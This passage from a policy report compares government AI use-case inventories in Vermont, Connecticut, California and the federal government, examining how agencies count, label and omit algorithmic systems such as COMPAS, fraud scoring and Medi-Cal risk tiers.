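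The automated CSRA score is also hard to correct. Corrections staff can override COMPAS and the parole recommendations, but the department says it cannot change a CSRA score. A person who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported their criminal history. The appeal might fix a mistaken conviction record, but it offers no obvious way to challenge the formula.

According to the entry, the University of California, Irvine revalidated the scoring program, but the entry gives no error rates or results by racial group. Even so, a prisoner, lawyer or legislator can learn from it what the score does and where to challenge it, which no entry in Connecticut's table makes possible.

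### The federal inventory

The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425 and Veterans Affairs with 367. About half, 1,818, were deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

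Agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact, nearly half of them at Veterans Affairs. FedScoop found that agencies rebutted OMB's presumption of high impact for another 110. The high-impact share was 12%, down from about 16% for the equivalent labels in 2024. Some of the decline comes from NASA, which has hundreds of research entries and only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the share would be about 14%.

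**How fast the inventory grew.** Some outlets reported growth of 105%, and others nearly 70%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, because OMB published two totals for 2024:

| 2024 total | Agencies | When | Growth to 3,611 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,757 | 37 | December 2024 | 105% |
| 2,133 | 41 | January 23, 2025 | 69% |

FedScoop reported the first total when the White House released the list. OMB kept adding to the list, and the second total is from its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. The 69% figure is better because it uses the more complete list. The two totals are easy to confuse. For example, Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, cites 2,133 as the earlier total but writes that the number more than doubled.

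Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. NASA had begun reporting research and development uses that it previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the growth is about 51%, and better reporting at other agencies probably accounts for some of that.

More entries did not always mean more information. Sorelle Friedler said that Veterans Affairs described its safeguards in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. Some agencies also do not maintain the required ID for each use, so readers can lose track of an entry if its name changes.

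### Why the totals cannot be ranked

The inventories are not a reliable way to compare how much AI Connecticut, Vermont and California use, because they count AI differently. Microsoft's Copilot assistants, for example, have one entry in Vermont's inventory and three in Connecticut's. The federal inventory lists AI by purpose, so it has 102 use cases that run on some version of Copilot, by Government Executive's count. California's has none, because a general writing assistant does not meet the state's high-risk test.

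The federal total also leaves out a lot of routine use, because agencies such as EPA publish their consolidated reports on commercial tools in a separate file. Connecticut includes similar tools in its main table, and they make up much of its list.

The lists also cover different stages of a system's life. About 9% of the federal entries are for retired uses, which Connecticut's law does not require to be listed. Vermont and Connecticut have nearly the same total, but only two products appear on both current lists, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the training software Articulate.

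### Fraud scoring in the four inventories

Fraud scoring allows a fairer comparison because all three states list a tool for it and the federal rules specifically cover it. The federal column below shows the questions on OMB's form about such a tool, since the answers vary by agency.

| | Vermont: Gen TAX | Connecticut: Kelmar Fraud Index | California: UI Fraud Detect | Federal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
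| What it checks | Tax returns | Claims | Unemployment insurance claims | Purpose and outputs |
| Data | "Tax information" | Claim submissions | Contact details, criminal records, phone location, third-party data | Data sources, personal information, demographic variables |
| Role in decisions | Supports them | "No" | Supports requests for more information | Whether the use is high-impact |
| Bias | Not tested | No details | Internal reviews, no results | Testing and impact assessment, if high-impact and deployed |
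| Appeal | Not given | Not given | Administrative law judge | Yes, if high-impact and deployed |

California's entry is the most useful. The Employment Development Department discloses that the tool, which it buys from Thomson Reuters, sorts claims into high, medium and low risk. The tool may use a claimant's criminal record or phone location. The department says that staff review all of the tool's output and that people it finds ineligible can appeal. It promises a thorough analysis "if any biases were detected" but does not report what its reviews have found.

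Connecticut describes its tool in one short sentence, without specifying the type of claim, what happens after the software flags one, or whether a person reviews the result.

Vermont's entry is more informative, and its wording has changed in a way that could matter to taxpayers waiting for refunds. In the 2024 and 2025 editions, Gen TAX flagged suspicious returns and held them "for human review". In the 2026 edition, it holds them "for later processing". The inventory doesn't explain whether the agency only reworded the entry or the Tax Department changed how it handles flagged returns.

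A tax tool like Gen TAX might not appear in California's inventory. CDT notes in its report that the six areas named in the state's law do not include taxes. But the law gives those areas only as examples, and CDT accepted unemployment insurance and cannabis packaging, which are not among them either.

The federal rules on fraud detection apply only if the tool counts as AI. Vermont classifies Gen TAX as a rules-based system, so a federal agency with the same software could leave it out of the inventory.

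## Outside checks on what the inventories leave out

Showing that a system is missing from an AI inventory requires other evidence that the government uses it, such as a contract, a staff manual or an old news story. Reporters and researchers have found such evidence in California. Most checks of the federal inventory have compared agencies' entries with the reporting rules, which exposes errors and doubtful labels but rarely a missing system.

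### California's report of no high-risk systems

After CDT reported that no state agency used a high-risk system, CalMatters (2025) pointed to two agencies whose algorithms were already public knowledge. The corrections department scored most prisoners on their risk of reoffending. Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* later reported that the department had used one of its tools, COMPAS, for at least a decade. In 2020, the Employment Development Department used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud, and then paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the winter holidays. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

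COMPAS is a clearer omission than the employment department's fraud algorithm. The department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the algorithm, because the details might help criminals. A year later, it described its Thomson Reuters fraud tool for CDT's second list, evidently without revealing its methods.

Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves. He said that even when CDT knew about a contract, "we don't know how or if they're using it". CDT's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the survey tells agencies that need help interpreting the law to contact their own lawyers, but it gives three worked examples of reportable systems, including one that recommends whether to approve or deny benefits.

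CalMatters also found three legislative staff analyses of a bill to require risk assessments for similar algorithms. They put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, even though the inventory listed no such systems. Porat said he couldn't fully explain the discrepancy, but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. That doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the inventory law also covers proposed systems.

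By June 2026 the official count had risen from zero to six systems in use. According to Johnson, the California Department of Technology (CDT) said it had evaluated the responses more thoroughly and met with agencies. But it interviewed only agencies that had already reported a system, so the interviews probably didn't uncover the six. CDT attributes the corrections department's three entries to a review departments made of their own systems. Press coverage may have prompted agencies to look harder, though nobody has shown that it did.

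Johnson also listed AI projects that the second report left out, including Poppy, an assistant that helps state employees draft documents and research policy, and the California State University's contract for ChatGPT. These omissions are probably not violations unless staff use the tools for consequential decisions. The state has a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, which the governor ordered in 2023, but CDT refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

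### Two systems that may still be missing

Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law requested the data behind CDT's first survey. In a July 2026 CalMatters commentary, *California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*, they say they received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency in a column labeled "Is ADS used" (automated decision system). They saw no sign that CDT had inquired further. A records request can miss phone calls and meetings, but CDT's account of the survey mentions only instructions, reminders and offers of help.

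They also named two systems that the second report omits. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, used in California's home-care program for elderly, blind and disabled people. The other assigns risk tiers to patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance program for people with low incomes.

**The home-care score.** A county social worker ranks how much help a person needs in 11 areas, such as bathing and eating, from 1 (independent) to 5 (unable to do any of it). The state's computer system then calculates a weighted average, as the California Department of Social Services' *All-County Letter No. 09-56* (2009) explains:

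Score = 1 + the sum of (rank − 1) × weight

The weights add up to 1 and come from the average hours of help that recipients statewide get for each task. Meal preparation has a weight of 0.222 and housework 0.038, so a one-point change in the meal ranking moves the score nearly six times as much as the same change in the housework ranking. In the letter's worked example, a person who needs substantial help with meals and moving around indoors, and can't do housework, laundry or shopping, scores 2.55.

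Medi-Cal's risk-tiering system uses thirteen machine-learning models to predict problems such as a health crisis or a failure to get needed care. Each month, the system uses these predictions to place members in a low, medium-rising or high-risk tier. The California Department of Health Care Services' *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) reports that more than half of the adults in the high-risk tier had a relevant bad outcome within a year, but that the tier included only 23% of all the adults who had such an outcome.

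California's law sets four main tests for a high-risk system:

| Legal test | Home-care score | Medi-Cal tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Derives from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI | Arguable | Yes |
| Issues simplified output | Yes, a score | Yes, a tier |
| Assists or replaces a discretionary decision | Yes, if staff use it to judge hours | Yes, on outreach and care |
| The decision has a legal or similarly significant effect | Yes, if it affects hours | Arguable |

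The law exempts calculators, and an official could say the home-care score comes from one. But the corrections department reported a parole tool that does a similarly simple calculation with ratings of a person's housing, employment and other circumstances.

The score may not determine anyone's hours, which is a better objection to listing it. Under the County of Orange Social Services Agency's *Needs Assessment Policy* (2024), staff set the time for each service by combining hourly guidelines with the individual rankings, which people assign, and staff can make exceptions. However, a letter from the California Department of Social Services describes the combined score as a way to compare clients and "evaluate proposed need". If staff still use it that way, it probably belongs in the inventory.

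The case for listing the Medi-Cal system is stronger. From January 1, 2027, health plans must use the tiers to prioritize outreach, guide how often they assess members, and connect people to services, according to the California Department of Health Care Services' *About RSST*. Similarly, the corrections department reported its reoffending score partly because the score sets priority for classes and job training. The health care department could still argue that the tiers' effect isn't significant enough, since a low tier doesn't cancel anyone's coverage. The inventory also covers systems in development, and the department's *RSST Transparency Document* (2025) described the algorithm almost a year before CDT's second report.

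The health department's public documentation for this system is more than 100 pages long, far longer than an inventory entry would be. But a patient would have to know that the algorithm exists before looking for this documentation.

### Do disclosure laws entrench the systems they list?

Copeland and Glaberson object more broadly to laws like California's. They argue that such laws accept from the start that agencies may automate decisions, and that the government then builds an expensive bureaucracy around the systems, which makes automated decisions a normal part of government. They also cite laws that require police to disclose surveillance technology. Departments have exploited loopholes in these laws and described their tools in vague or favorable terms.

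The police examples are better evidence that disclosure can fail than that it entrenches AI systems. California's corrections department used COMPAS for years before any inventory listed it, so the inventory can't explain why the department adopted it. The argument needs evidence that agencies find it harder to drop a system once it is listed, and the commentary gives no such case. The cost argument is also weak for this law, which requires little more than a survey and a report. The estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars were for the separate bill on risk assessments.

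The case for disclosure is also political. *Calculated Need*, Upturn's study of home-care algorithms, argues that states turn the question of who deserves care into a technical one, partly by hiding the algorithms from the public. Upturn also argues that no good automated tools exist for these decisions, so one can support disclosure without accepting the systems.

California's inventory has been useful even when it was wrong. Journalists could test the state's official claim that it had zero systems, and prisoners and students could learn details from the second report about software that affects them. Outsiders can also use federal inventories to follow trends. GAO used them to find that generative AI use at selected agencies grew ninefold from 2023 to 2024.

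Copeland and Glaberson are right that the law relies on agencies to report their own AI use, with no process to verify their answers, and that disclosure is no substitute for limits on use. California's bill to restrict decisions based solely on automated output failed in 2026, while the reporting requirement stayed in place. But a government can require disclosure and also limit use, as the federal government does with its rules for high-impact AI.

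### Federal checks

In late 2022, roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published an AI use case inventory. Stanford HAI's later study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, checked which agencies had publicly posted their required plans for complying with OMB's AI rules. It found that 55 had released a plan or a written determination about their AI use, a significant improvement on earlier assessments, though the detail varied widely. This method can show that an agency published a document, but not that the document is complete.

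GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) went further by checking the entries themselves and interviewing officials. Of the 23 civilian agencies it covered, 20 had reported 1,241 use cases in fiscal 2022, of which 888 were public. Only five of the 20 had provided complete information for every use. At the other 15, GAO found several kinds of error:

- Thirteen agencies left out required facts, such as the stage of development or the office responsible.
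- Nine included research projects that the rules excluded, 277 in all.
- Four listed some uses twice.
- Two included software that they later decided wasn't AI.

Officials blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions, among other things. Some agencies were slow to fix the problems. GAO still found gaps when it reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's 2023 inventory.

Many of these errors made the lists too long. NASA reported 390 uses for fiscal 2022, and GAO faulted it for including research. The jump in NASA's total in 2025 therefore probably came in part from the agency returning to its earlier way of counting.

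GAO's audit is therefore weak evidence that agencies left systems out. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites it and another source for "substantial underreporting and inconsistent categorization". The audit supports the claim of inconsistent categorization much better than the claim of underreporting.

By 2026 the main problem was how agencies labeled their uses. Brookings analyzed three years of inventories and interviewed 11 current and former federal employees. It found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk management. That figure includes uses with safeguards that agencies described as still in progress. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so some of the gaps may reflect unfinished work on systems that were already running.

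Brookings also found offices classifying similar uses differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the high-impact label when AI output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". Both classifications can be correct, since an output can be the main basis for a decision without being the only one. The Justice Department's entries for PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend, are more clearly inconsistent. Two of its offices listed what appears to be the same tool, but only one labeled it high-impact.

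FedScoop compared the share of high-impact uses at each agency and found a very low share at the Department of Health and Human Services, which is surprising given the department's work. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test was "extremely narrow".

### Why systems go missing

Agencies classify their own systems in both California and the federal government, but the consequences differ. A California agency can keep a system off the list by deciding it isn't high-risk, while a federal agency must still list a use it decides isn't high-impact, unless another exception applies. Outsiders can therefore see the federal label and challenge it. This let Brookings identify 32 uses that had lost their high-impact status. Vermont and Connecticut list systems regardless of risk, but officials there still decide which systems meet the definition.

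The California and federal definitions exclude some software by design, and Vermont's technology agency narrowed its list without a change in the law.

**The laws behind all four inventories exempt whole institutions.** In California, courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders, according to Johnson, but the state's law doesn't cover courts. It can also be unclear which bodies are exempt. CalMatters reported that Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, didn't have to answer CDT's survey, but CDT lists it among the agencies that did.

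**Nobody routinely checks for missing systems.** None of the four schemes appears to require anyone to compare the inventory with an independent record of the software in use. The outside checks by CalMatters and by Copeland and Glaberson covered only California, so they don't show how complete the Vermont and Connecticut lists are.

An agency may not know which AI systems its staff use. In 2021, GAO examined 20 federal agencies that employed law enforcement officers and owned or used face recognition. Most did not track their employees' use of systems belonging to other organizations, such as state police or private companies. GAO told 13 agencies to start tracking this use, and 10 had done so by November 2023. An inventory survey sent to headquarters would probably have missed those systems, even if officials answered honestly.
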